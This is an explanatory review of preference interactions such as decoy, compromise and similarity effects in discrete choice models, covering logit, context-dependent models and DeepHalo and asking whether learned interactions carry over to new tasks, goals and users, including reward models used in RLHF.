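# Testing whether learned preference interactions transfer across tasks and user goals

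## What it means for one option to change another's appeal

A preference interaction occurs when the presence or features of a third option change how appealing one option is relative to another. For example, a shopper torn between two laptops may settle on one of them once a third, plainly worse laptop is placed next to it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented such effects since the 1970s. Economists built their most widely used model of choice on the assumption that these effects do not happen, and AI developers now use that model to learn from people which of two machine-written answers is better.

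People fit a choice model in one setting, the source, and then use it in another, the target, where the task, the goal or the people choosing may differ. The model can predict most choices in the target correctly and still be wrong about how a third option changes the appeal of the other two. Good overall predictions in the target therefore don't show that the interactions learned in the source still hold there.

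### Choice sets, utility and the logit model

A choice set is the set of options available to a person on one occasion. In the simplest models, each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. Real people are less consistent. Tomlinson and Benson (2020) point out in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* that diners who see the same menu on two visits often order different dishes. Random utility models account for this by giving each utility a fixed part and a random part that varies between occasions. The chooser takes the option with the highest total on that occasion.

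The logit model is the random utility model in which the random parts are independent of each other and follow the Gumbel distribution, a curve close to the normal one. The choice probabilities then have a short formula. Take the exponential of each option's fixed utility V, and divide it by the sum of the exponentials for the whole choice set:

P(i) = exp(V_i) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_J)]

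A textbook chapter on travel demand, *The Multinomial Logit Model*, gives the example of a commuter whose utilities are −0.5 for driving alone, −1.5 for sharing a car and −3 for public transport. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.223 and 0.050, which sum to about 0.88, so the shares are 69%, 25% and 6%. Adding the same amount to all three utilities doesn't change the shares, because they depend only on the differences between utilities, but multiplying all three by a common factor does. This factor is the scale parameter, which is larger when choices are less noisy. Doubling it turns a 73/27 split between two options into 88/12.

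With two options, the formula simplifies to P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))). This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it for paired comparisons in 1952.

If the commuter can no longer take public transport, driving and sharing rise to 73% and 27%, but the odds between them stay at 2.7 to 1. The utility of public transport is in the denominator of both probabilities, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), means that adding or removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Train (2003), in *Logit*, recounts that Luce derived the logit formula from IIA in 1959 and that McFadden completed the link to random utility in 1974.

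Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is convenient because it lets an analyst fit one model to people who face different choice sets and predict the share of an option that does not exist yet. IIA also rules out interactions between options, so the question of whether they transfer does not arise.

IIA can be badly wrong. In the standard counterexample, which *The Multinomial Logit Model* also covers, two-thirds of commuters drive and one-third take a blue bus. A rival company then puts a red bus on the same route at the same times. One would expect the bus riders to split evenly between the colours, so that two-thirds of commuters still drive and one-sixth take each bus. The logit model has to keep the odds of car to blue bus at 2 to 1, so it predicts that half will drive and a quarter will take each bus, which means a quarter of the drivers would switch to the bus just because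 it now comes in a second colour.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Psychologists call a change in choices that comes from the make-up of the choice set a context effect. They have concentrated on three.

The attraction effect, or asymmetric dominance effect, goes back to *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982). In an example from *Attraction to similar options*, a cinema sells a small popcorn for $3 and a large one for $6.50. Neither is better on both size and price. The cinema then adds a medium popcorn for $7, which is smaller and more expensive than the large but still bigger than the small. Many experiments have found that a decoy like this moves people towards the option that dominates it, here the large.

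In the compromise effect, an option becomes more appealing when it lies between two others. A diner choosing between a $20 and a $35 bottle of wine may find the $35 bottle more tempting once a $60 bottle is on the list, because the $35 bottle is now the middle option.

In the similarity effect, a new option draws more choices away from the option it resembles than from the others. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* illustrates this with a buyer who is indifferent between a good, expensive car and a modest, cheap one. When a second modest, cheap car is added, the buyer becomes more likely to choose the expensive car than the first cheap one. The two buses are the extreme case of this effect, which is called vote splitting in elections.

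These descriptions leave out a distinction that Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues draw in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* between weak and strong effects. An effect is weak if the new option shifts the odds between the old ones in favour of one of them, and strong if it raises an old option's share of choices. Any weak effect breaks IIA. A strong effect also breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option can never increase the share of one already there. Every random utility model obeys regularity as long as its utilities do not depend on the choice set. For the compromise effect, they judge the evidence for the weak version much more solid than the evidence for the strong one. Some experimenters add a decoy to a pair, while others compare two sets of three that differ only in the decoy. A shift between two such sets does not establish that either decoy raised any option's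 share above what it was in the pair.

The effects can also conflict. If a new option is similar to A but slightly worse in every respect, the attraction effect should help A because the new option is inferior to it, while the similarity effect should hurt A relative to B because the new option competes with A. Davis-Stober and colleagues use this kind of conflict to argue that researchers must say whether they predict that an effect will occur or only claim that it can. Context effects are also fragile in the laboratory. For transfer, these conflicts put the sign of an interaction in doubt, as well as its size.

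Adding an option can change the relative popularity of two others even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two-thirds of the commuters would never take a bus and the rest would never drive. When the red bus arrives, the bus riders split evenly between red and blue, and the odds of car to blue bus go from 2:1 to 4:1, so IIA fails in the totals. Tomlinson and Benson make this point about mixed logit models, which average over groups with different fixed preferences, so the context effects they produce appear only in the aggregate. An interaction of this kind depends on the mix of people and can change if the mix does.

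### A decoy that helps and then hurts

Suppose options A and B both have utility 0, so each gets half the choices. If a decoy D with utility −2 were added and IIA held, D would get 6% of the choices, drawn equally from A and B. Suppose instead that D raises A's utility by 0.5 under the goal people had when the data were collected, but lowers it by 0.5 under another goal.

| Situation | Utility of A | Share of A | Share of B | Share of D |
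|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0 | 50% | 50% | – |
| D added, no interaction | 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| D added, first goal | 0.5 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| D added, second goal | −0.5 | 35% | 57% | 8% |

A's main effect, the part of its utility that does not depend on the other options, is 0 throughout. The interaction raises or lowers A's utility by half a point. A model that learned the first row of interactions and applied them to the second goal would predict 59% for A and recommend it, although 57% of people want B. A model with no interactions would predict a tie, which is also wrong but does not push anyone towards the less popular option.

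A's share rises only if the boost exceeds about 0.13. Had D raised A by only 0.1, A's share would have fallen from 50% to 49%, even though its odds against B would have improved to 1.1 to 1. An analyst who looks only at shares will therefore miss small interactions.

### Goals that change weights

A goal can change what people choose without any interaction between options. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* fitted a model of the decision process to people's food choices under different goals. When people had a health goal, healthiness influenced their choices more than when they chose naturally, and tastiness influenced them less. In a logit model, this is a change of weights. Suppose a salad scores 1 on health and 0 on taste, a burger scores the reverse, and both attributes have weight 1, so the dishes tie. A health goal that changes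 the weights to 2 for health and 0.5 for taste gives the salad 82% of the choices. IIA still holds, so adding soup to the menu doesn't change the odds of salad to burger under either goal.

Options interact when the set available changes how much weight a person gives each feature. Tomlinson and Benson illustrate this with invented restaurants described by price, speed of service and wine list. As the average price of the available restaurants rises, the diner cares more about wine and less about speed. When the choice is between Burger Express and Steak Deluxe, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favor of the burger restaurant. Adding the expensive Château Caviar lowers those odds to about 2 to 1 and raises the steakhouse's share from 12% to 29%, although neither the steakhouse nor the diner's goal has changed.

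A user's goal is distinct from the effect one option has on another's appeal, but it can alter that effect, for example by changing the relative importance of attributes. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) contrasts the compromise effect, in which the middle of three options gains compared with its pairings with both extremes, with polarization, in which it gains compared with only one of those pairings. Earlier work attributed polarization to differences in the attributes' importance. If that is right, a goal that changes their relative importance could turn one pattern into the other.

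A user's goal can also change which options dominate others. The medium popcorn is a decoy for the large because buyers want more popcorn for less money. For someone trying to eat less, the medium has an advantage over the large, and the small beats both on size and price. The tubs and prices are the same, but the options no longer have the dominance relationship that the attraction effect needs.

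A change in an option's own utility is easy to confuse in data with a change in an interaction. In the decoy example, if the second goal leaves the interaction at +0.5 but raises B's own utility to 1, the shares with D present are 37% for A, 60% for B and 3% for D. Reversing the interaction instead gives similar shares of 35%, 57% and 8%. Choices between A and B without D distinguish the two cases. Adding D raises A's share from 27% to 37% if B's utility rose, but lowers it from 50% to 35% if the interaction reversed.

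### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human or AI judgments to score the outputs of an AI system. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The training data are prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains how this approach descends from the choice models above, with the prompt as the situation, the answers as the options and the score as the utility. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

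A trained reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt. Developers also use the scores to filter training data.

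A standard reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of which answers it competes with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models, and *RLHF and IIA* (2023) traces perverse incentives in RLHF to the underlying assumption, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The assumption carries over to the trained system. In Zeng and colleagues' exact solution for the reinforcement learning step, the odds between two answers depend on their scores and on how likely the original model was to write them, but not on any third answer.

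A standard reward model scores each answer in light of the prompt, so it can learn that the user's goal changes how much a quality such as brevity counts. A request for a short answer, for example, can raise the scores of short answers. But the model scores each answer separately, so it can't represent an interaction between answers. A pairwise preference model takes two answers together and gives the probability that the first is preferred, which at least lets each answer affect how the other is judged.

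### New tasks, new goals, new users

In transfer to a new task, the format, the domain or the way the question is asked changes. Shoppers may see the same products in a table and then in a list, or a model fitted to laptop purchases may be used to predict hotel bookings. For reward models, a typical case is training on pairs of chat answers and then picking the best of sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem.

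In a related result, Malik and colleagues found that a language model did significantly worse when the prompts used to train its reward model differed in distribution from those used in the reinforcement learning step. But their reward models were Bradley-Terry models, which have no interactions between answers, so the result is evidence about how well scores transfer, not about whether interactions do.

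A new goal can change what counts as a good choice even when the people and the options stay the same. Examples are the cinema-goer who wants to eat less and a programmer who wanted readable code yesterday but wants fast code today.

In transfer to new users, the task and goal stay the same but the people change. A company may train a reward model on the judgments of a few hundred paid annotators and deploy it for millions of customers. Some customers may respond to a decoy differently from the annotators, and as a group they may have a different mix of tastes even if each individual responds in the same way.

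In practice, the task, the goal and the users tend to change together. For example, a reward model might be trained on annotators' ratings of chat answers and then used to choose code for engineers who care most about speed. If the interactions it learned fail there, the failure alone does not show which change was responsible.

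## Four views on whether learned interactions carry over

Researchers disagree about how often to expect an interaction to fail in a new setting. Some think interactions come from the way any chooser compares options. A second group thinks each task produces its own interactions, a third would leave interactions out of models altogether, and a fourth thinks the question has no general answer. Most of these researchers wrote about human choice, not learned models, so some of the conclusions about transfer are extrapolations from their arguments.

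### Interactions as a general feature of choice

Marketing researchers often explained context effects by things that matter to shoppers, such as loss aversion. In that explanation, buyers comparing products give disadvantages more weight than advantages. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) argues that this is too narrow. Participants picked the largest of three rectangles, with height and width in place of price and quality. The paper reports all three of the main context effects, although the compromise effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Nobody gains or loses anything when a rectangle is a little taller, so loss aversion is a poor explanation for these results. The paper concludes that context effects are a fundamental part of how people make decisions, and that one explanation should cover all the tasks.

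Evidence from other species strengthens the case. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists reports of the attraction effect in monkeys, honeybees, hummingbirds and even slime moulds, which have no nervous system.

If one process produces interactions everywhere, a model that has captured the process in the source should not have to learn it again in the target. The model can't score each option separately, though, because such scores can't produce an attraction effect. Suppose X and Y each have a decoy, D_X and D_Y, and every option has a fixed strength that raises its own chance of being chosen and lowers its rivals' chances. People choose X more often when the third option is D_X than when it is D_Y, so D_X must be weaker than D_Y. But they choose Y less often when the third option is D_X, so D_X must also be stronger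 than D_Y, and no set of strengths can satisfy both conditions.

Trueblood and her co-authors concede that the effects vary in size from task to task, and suggest that they may shrink when people respond faster. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect the direction of an interaction to carry over than its size.

A tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many other tables of data, comes closest to learning once and reusing the result. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes two ways to apply one to a new group of shoppers. An analyst can keep the network's weights fixed and supply the new group's choices as input, or train the network further on the new group. Only the first relies entirely on what the network already learned, which is general regularities in tables. These do not necessarily include interactions between options.

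### Preferences that people build during the task

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people facing a complex or unfamiliar decision build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", so the result depends on how they are asked. His main example is a pair of bets. The safer bet has 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one has 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose the two about equally often, but about 88% of the time they set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when naming a price and more on the chances of winning when choosing.

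These reversals come from changing the question rather than adding an option, so they are not preference interactions. They are relevant because a third option can affect choices by changing the weights people give to attributes, as changing the question does. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* applies this idea to context effects and predicts that they will be weaker when people state prices than when they choose.

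The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, with Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, argued that people look for a reason to choose, and that different descriptions and questions bring different reasons to mind. For example, a laptop being better than another in every way is a good reason to buy it, but only if the shopper notices.

Noticing is also central to *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth. Most models of context effects take the options' attributes as given and describe how a person deliberates about them. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth think the effects are elusive because of an earlier step, when the person forms a mental picture of the options. Suppose option A is better than its decoy by one unit on each of two attributes, and the chooser perceives each difference with an independent, normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation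 of half a unit, A looks better on both attributes 96% of the time. If the standard deviation is two units, this falls to 48%, so the chooser often misses the advantage that the attraction effect depends on. Even with a rough picture, the chooser can still see that A and the decoy are alike. A hurried chooser may therefore treat the decoy as a close rival of A, which produces a similarity effect and favours B.

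An interaction estimated in one task then depends on both the options and that task, so researchers have to measure it again for any other task. Taken literally, this view would make choice models nearly useless, since any two tasks differ in some way. Spektor and colleagues narrow it to three features that matter: how the options are laid out, how concrete their attributes are, and how long people deliberate.

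Simonson later argued against a sweeping version of the idea that preferences are constructed. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which show most clearly when they experience a product. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to him, calls the notion of inherent preferences unclear but agrees that preferences can be stable, and argues that stability is compatible with construction. Neither position requires interactions to be stable. A diner's liking for sweet wine, a main effect, could last for years while their tendency to choose the middle bottle changes with the layout of the wine list.

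### Menus as information

Shlomi Sher, Craig McKenzie and colleagues agree that people construct preferences during a task, but think they often do so sensibly. The usual argument that context effects are irrational assumes that people learn nothing from the options they are shown. Someone who has never bought a sound system doesn't know what level of harmonic distortion is normal, and the systems in the shop may be the best evidence available. The buyer uses them to form a belief about the market, then values each system based on that belief. Both steps can be reasonable, and the resulting choices can still violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

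The compromise effect can arise when a diner who knows little about wine, except that her tastes are about average, treats the list as a rough guide to what people want and orders from the middle. Adding an expensive bottle moves the middle up.

Sher and McKenzie use two groups to test whether beliefs can account for an effect. People in the first group see different menus and report what they think the market looks like. People in the second group receive these beliefs as background information, and each judges a single option. If their judgments reproduce the effect, the beliefs were enough to produce it. The effect was reproduced when people set salaries for two job applicants, one who had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar programming language and one who had written 70. That experiment compared judging the applicants together with judging them separately, and did not add a third option.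 Earlier work by Drazen Prelec and colleagues found that similar inferences explain at least part of the attraction and compromise effects.

This account implies that an interaction should vanish when people know that the menu is random, meaning unrelated to the market. A random sample of real products would still be informative, but if shoppers know that a computer made up the options, the presence of a decoy is not evidence of anything. The interaction should also fade as shoppers come to know the market. An interaction learned from shops where sellers choose the range with customers in mind would then carry over to similar shops, but not to a survey with computer-generated products.

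This explanation is unlikely to be complete. A person looking for the largest of three rectangles has little need for general beliefs about rectangles, yet Trueblood and her co-authors reported context effects in that task. Sher and McKenzie also accept that some effects come from shifts of attention and that others may not be rational at all.

### Scoring each option alone

A developer may care less about why interactions occur than about whether it is safe to rely on them. Economists have a general argument for caution. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) argues that economists may get more use from a model that makes some errors in many settings than from one that is nearly perfect in only one, because what people learn in one setting can inform decisions elsewhere. A very flexible model could have fitted almost any pattern in the source,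 so its good fit is weak evidence that the pattern it learned is the right one. The same fit is stronger evidence when the model rules out most patterns.

In reward modelling, the simple option is to score each answer on its own. This is the standard form in RLHF, although *RewardAnything* (2025) counts pairwise comparison as a second dominant approach. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a model that writes a list of criteria for each image, checks the image against them and gives a score, without seeing any competing image. They argue that the criteria vary from case to case but that tasks can share the process of deriving and applying them.

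Supporters can also argue that much of what a judge adds when comparing two answers is not worth carrying over. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that forcing an AI judge to name a winner can turn a weak or non-existent preference into an unstable verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, swayed AI judges more when they compared answers than when they scored them singly. A model trained on such verdicts could learn interactions that reflect the judging procedure rather than what users want. Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments, though this has no bearing on transfer. *RewardAnything* points out that ten answers need only ten scores but 45 pairwise comparisons.

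Some people who work with AI judges disagree. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that judges are far more reliable at picking the better of two answers than at scoring an answer, as long as the evaluator balances the order in which the answers appear. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pairwise models when relative quality matters more than an absolute score.

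The argument from simplicity also has a gap. Leaving interactions out means assuming they are zero in every setting, which is a strong claim if attraction effects are common. Liang argues for models that rule things out, and a model with interactions can do that too. For example, a logit model with one extra parameter, a fixed bonus for any option that dominates another, is simple by most standards but still contains an interaction. The economists' argument supports using that model rather than a large neural network, but it doesn't justify setting the bonus to zero.

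### Asking which mechanism differs

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who developed the theory of transportability, would reject a general answer, because in their theory whether a causal effect carries over depends on which of the mechanisms behind it differ between source and target. They mark these differences on causal graphs called selection diagrams.

Suppose a decoy raises one product's share by 10 percentage points among first-time buyers and has no effect on experienced ones. In a source population where 80% of buyers are first-timers, the share rises by 8 points. If only 20% are first-timers in the target population and nothing else differs, the rise will be 2 points, which an analyst can calculate by reweighting the buyers, without a new experiment. If the source and target buyers differ only in something that doesn't affect how they respond to decoys, the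 8-point rise carries over unchanged. But if the target has a new page layout that keeps first-timers from seeing that the decoy is inferior, reweighting can't give the right number, and the analyst needs new data.

Trueblood and colleagues later proposed a mechanism concrete enough for this kind of reasoning. In their framework, a person compares two options at a time on one attribute. The better option gains preference in proportion to the difference, and the other loses the same amount. Suppose option A has the values 6 and 4 on two attributes, B has 4 and 6, and decoy D has 5 and 3, so that A beats D on both. If the person attends to both attributes equally, comparing A with B favours neither on average, while comparing A or B with D gives that option an average gain of 1. The option that the person compares with D more often therefore wins. People who spend more time on similar pairs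 will mostly compare A with D, so A wins, which is the attraction effect. If they spend more time on dissimilar pairs, B wins and the effect reverses.

An interaction can thus change sign while the process that produces it stays the same, so Trueblood could be right that the process is general and Spektor right that the effects depend on the task. A model that had learned only "D helps A" would fail when the sign changed, but one that had learned the comparison process could succeed if it also had information about where people look.

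That last condition makes this position hard to use, because someone has to know, or be willing to assume, what differs between the two settings. A developer with a reward model and a new group of customers often doesn't, and then the answer "it depends" is correct but of little help.

### The questions that divide the views

The views differ most clearly on what happens when the task changes. If Trueblood is right, an interaction should usually keep its direction, though its size may change. Slovic's argument doesn't guarantee that either will stay the same. In Sher and McKenzie's account, transfer depends on whether people can learn as much from the new menus as from the old ones.

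A new goal is a harder test of the idea of a general process. If people are asked for the smallest rectangle instead of the largest, the decoy changes from the worst option to the best. A relation defined by the goal could still carry over, such as "an option gains when it beats a similar one at what the person wants". A model that has tied the interaction to height and width would predict the new choices incorrectly.

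New users may respond differently as individuals, or only the mix of people may have changed. Pearl and Bareinboim's approach can handle a change in the mix if the analyst knows which characteristics matter and has measured them. According to the menu account, knowledge of the market should be one of those characteristics.

Whether flexible models lose more accuracy than simple ones in a new setting is partly a separate question. Liang notes that a modeller may make a model flexible on purpose, because all populations may be averse to risk but to different degrees. One could treat interactions the same way, keeping their form but re-estimating their strength in each setting. A model without interactions cannot lose accuracy from interactions that fail to transfer, so a smaller drop in its accuracy proves little. It is more useful to compare how accurately the two models predict choices in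 the new setting, both overall and where a third option matters.

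## How choice models learn interactions and what data they need

An interaction can transfer to a new setting only if the model can represent it and the choices in the source data determine its size. A model can represent an interaction and predict well even when the data don't determine the interaction's size.

### The parts of a utility

The most general choice model is the universal logit, which McFadden and colleagues introduced in 1977. It gives every option a separate utility in every choice set and puts those utilities into the usual logit formula. It can reproduce any pattern of choices, so it makes no prediction for unobserved choice sets.

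In *A New Class of Market Share Models* (1985), Batsell and Polking measured the effects that competing products have on each other's market shares, without assuming anything about which attributes drive the choice. Later authors apply the same idea to utilities. They write the utility of option A in a set as a sum:

u(A in the set) = A's own value + the effect of each other option + the extra effect of each pair of other options + … + the extra effect of all the others together

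Each term is a difference between utilities. The effect of D on A is A's utility when D is present minus A's utility when it is the only option. The extra effect of the pair D and E is their joint effect on A minus their separate effects: u(A with D and E) − u(A with D) − u(A with E) + u(A alone). *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches these terms to known context effects. A decoy has a positive effect on the option that dominates it, and a similar rival has a negative one. The compromise effect needs a pair term because it depends on both extremes being present.

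The number of parameters grows quickly. With n options, the effects of groups of k other options take C(n, k) × (n − k − 1) free parameters, where C(n, k) is the number of such groups. For ten options, that is 9 parameters for the options' own values, 80 for the effects of single options and 315 for the effects of pairs. A model with the first two sets has 89 parameters, adding the effects of pairs raises the total to 404, and the full universal logit has 4,097.

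Zhang and colleagues illustrate the terms with an invented soft-drink market from Batsell and Polking's work. Buyers mainly decide between a cola and a non-cola, and cola buyers nearly always take Pepsi over Coke. With only Coke and 7-Up on sale, each gets half the choices. Adding Pepsi makes the shares 49% for Pepsi, 1% for Coke and 50% for 7-Up, so the odds of Coke to 7-Up fall from 1:1 to 1:50. On the logarithmic scale that logit models use, Pepsi's effect on Coke relative to 7-Up is −3.9. Adding Sprite instead changes the same odds by +0.1. Adding both changes them by −3.8, the sum of the separate effects, so the pair has no extra effect here.

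As with the commuters and the two buses, the same shares would arise if half the buyers always wanted a cola and the other half never did, so the −3.9 could reflect the mix of buyers instead of a change in anyone's tastes.

### Effects between named options

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, keep the own values and single-option effects and set all other terms to zero. Their context-dependent random utility model (CDM) combines the own values with the effects, leaving one number for each ordered pair of options, the amount that z adds to or subtracts from the utility of x. The utility of x is the sum of these numbers over the other options in the set.

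With many options, even this model has too many free parameters: 14,279 for a set of 120 photographs. The low-rank version gives each option two short vectors, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them, and multiplies one option's response vector by another's effect vector to get each effect. With two numbers in each vector, 120 photographs need only 480 parameters.

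Seshadri and colleagues fitted the model to two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, covering 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips. The low-rank CDM predicted the held-out 20% of choices better than both the logit and the mixed logit, whatever the length of the vectors. They also fitted it to 3,355 judgments in which people picked which of three nature photographs was least like the other two. A beach is the odd one out when shown with two mountains, but not when shown with a mountain and another beach, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) cannot hold. The CDM again did better on the held-out 20%. In each case, the held-out choices came from the same survey or photo task as the training choices.

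### Effects between features

Tomlinson and Benson attach interactions to features instead of named options. In their linear context logit, each option i has a vector of features x_i, and the weights on those features shift with the average features of the set, x_S:

utility of i in S = (θ + A x_S) · x_i

The vector θ holds the basic weights, as in an ordinary logit. Each entry of the matrix A measures how much the average of one feature changes the weight on another. With d features the model has d² + d parameters, so five hotel features need 30 parameters however many hotels there are.

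In the restaurant example from the first section, A has only two nonzero entries, the effects of average price on the weights of speed and wine. These two entries are enough to predict the effect of adding a restaurant that appears nowhere in the data. If a noodle bar as cheap as Burger Express opens, the average price falls, speed counts for more, and the odds of choosing Burger Express over Steak Deluxe rise from about 7:1 to about 28:1.

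This simplification limits the model to averages. Two sets with the same average features get the same weights, even if only one of them contains a decoy. Tomlinson and Benson leave to future work the effects that depend on how several options relate to each other, such as the compromise effect.

They tested the model on seven datasets about hotels, cars, sushi and the shapes of electoral districts, and on 13 social networks, where the choice is whom a person contacts next. Adding interactions significantly improved the fit in four of the seven datasets and all 13 networks, but it significantly improved held-out prediction in only two of the datasets and nine of the networks. They measured prediction by the position of the chosen option in the model's ranking, from 0 for first to 1 for last. This improved only from 0.386 to 0.380 for hotels, but from 0.189 to 0.144 in a network of trust between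 Bitcoin traders.

The sushi data are the most informative about cause, because each respondent ranked ten kinds drawn at random from a hundred. People given oilier sets showed a stronger aversion to oily sushi. But the model's held-out predictions for sushi were no better than the logit's, so a real interaction may not improve prediction much.

The held-out choices were a random fifth for the seven general datasets and the most recent choices for the networks. The network split is therefore a mild test of whether the effects last over time, though only within the same network and with the same features.

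### Interactions built up layer by layer

Neural networks can express richer interactions. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two designs. The first scores an option beside each of the others in turn and then combines the scores, so it can only capture the effect of one other option at a time. The second summarises the whole set and then scores each option against the summary. This allows effects of larger groups, but Zhang and colleagues object that it mixes these effects together, so the effect of a pair of options can't be distinguished from the effect of a single option.

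DeepHalo is designed to keep the groups separate. It first uses the same small network to turn each option's features into a vector. The first layer averages these vectors over the set to get a few summary numbers. To update option A, the layer multiplies the summary by a transformed copy of A's original vector and adds the result to A's current vector. Since the summary is an average, each added term involves A and one other option.

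The second layer repeats this with the updated vectors. D's vector now carries the influence of E, so averaging it into the summary and applying that summary to A brings in the joint effect of D and E. A third layer adds groups of three, and so on. A's final utility is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last vector. An analyst who wants nothing beyond pairs stops after two layers. For large sets, a faster variant squares the vectors, which doubles the maximum group size with each layer after the first, so five layers cover groups of up to 16.

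Zhang and colleagues compared models on the two San Francisco surveys and on bookings at one hotel, using only the options' labels. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods on held-out choices, and lower is better.

| Data | Logit, no interactions | Single-option effects | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to work | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.807 |
| Shopping trips | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.526 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.748 |

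For trips to work, these scores mean that the models typically gave the option people took a probability of 39%, 44% and 45%. Single-option effects account for most of the gain in all three datasets. On the shopping trips, a DeepHalo model limited to the effects of single options and pairs fitted the training data almost as well as one with every order of interaction (1.5339 against 1.5331).

Zhang and colleagues also include an ordinary neural network, which outperforms the single-option model on all three datasets. They describe the network as blind to context, but it must have used the rest of the set. Without features, a model that doesn't use the other options can only give each option a fixed utility, which makes it the logit model.

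A second experiment with such a network is more relevant to transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained the full network on simulated choices with no interactions beyond pairs, then removed its more complicated interactions, as one might do to carry only the simple ones to a new setting. The full network fitted these choices about as well as DeepHalo, with a score of 0.09. After the removal, the fit worsened and the score rose to 0.76. The network had spread the simple effects over terms that offset each other, so its pair terms meant little on their own.

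When models use features, it is harder to tell whether better predictions come from interactions or from flexibility. On 81,086 London trips, the logit had a held-out score of 0.864 and DeepHalo 0.643, where lower is better. RUMnet, a neural model that Zhang and colleagues class as free of context effects, scored 0.683, so about four-fifths of the gain was available without interactions. On 275,609 hotel searches from the travel site Expedia, the share was about half. Here too, the held-out choices came from the same datasets as the training choices.

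### Who was offered what

If people with different tastes see different options, a model can learn interactions that do not exist and still pass a held-out test. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) illustrate this in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* with people choosing a pet. A quarter are cat people, who pick a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick one 75% of the time. Nobody picks a fish. Three-quarters of dog people are offered a fish as well as a cat and a dog, but only a quarter of cat people are. An analyst who can't tell the two groups apart will find that dogs get 50% of the choices without a fish on offer and 70% with one. If everyone saw both sets, dogs would get 62.5% with or without the fish.

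A model that learned "fish make dogs more appealing" would predict held-out choices better than one that didn't, as long as the choice sets were assigned to people in the same way. Its predictions would fail in a shop that showed the fish to everyone.

This is a serious problem for the San Francisco surveys, which supply much of the evidence above. The compilers of the data inferred each person's options from their circumstances. Walking was an option only for destinations less than four miles away, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. When Tomlinson and colleagues added information about the travellers to the models, the interactions were no longer significant for trips to work (p = 0.08) or for shopping trips (p = 0.36). Small interactions may still exist, but the better held-out fit of the CDM and DeepHalo on these surveys is weak evidence that one way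 of travelling changes the appeal of another.

Tomlinson and colleagues show that a logit with no interactions leads to essentially the same formula as the CDM if the list of options a person was offered is used as a substitute for missing facts about that person. "A car makes the bus less appealing" and "people who have a car like the bus less" then lead to the same model. Without information about the choosers, no amount of choice data can separate the two explanations.

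In one simulation, the choice sets were made to depend more and more on the choosers' tastes. As this dependence grew, the CDM's predictions improved on held-out choices from the same source but got worse on randomly drawn sets. Better held-out scores can therefore accompany worse transfer.

Interactions in the Expedia data remained significant after the same kind of adjustment, but the available facts, such as the number of children in the party, reveal little about taste in hotels. Reweighting the searches to imitate random sets weakened the interactions involving price but did not remove them. Tomlinson and Benson had found a clearer case in a survey about cars. In their model, trucks were more appealing in sets with more trucks, and they then learned from the survey's design that people had been offered vehicles like the one they planned to buy.

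### What choices can and cannot reveal

Random sets remove that problem, but they don't make every term measurable. Only differences in utility affect logit probabilities, so an analyst could add the same amount to every utility in one set, and a different amount in the next set, without changing any prediction. In the first section's decoy example, A, B and D had utilities of 0.5, 0 and −2 under the first goal. Utilities of 0, −0.5 and −2.5 give the same shares, so nobody can tell from choices whether D made A more attractive or B less attractive.

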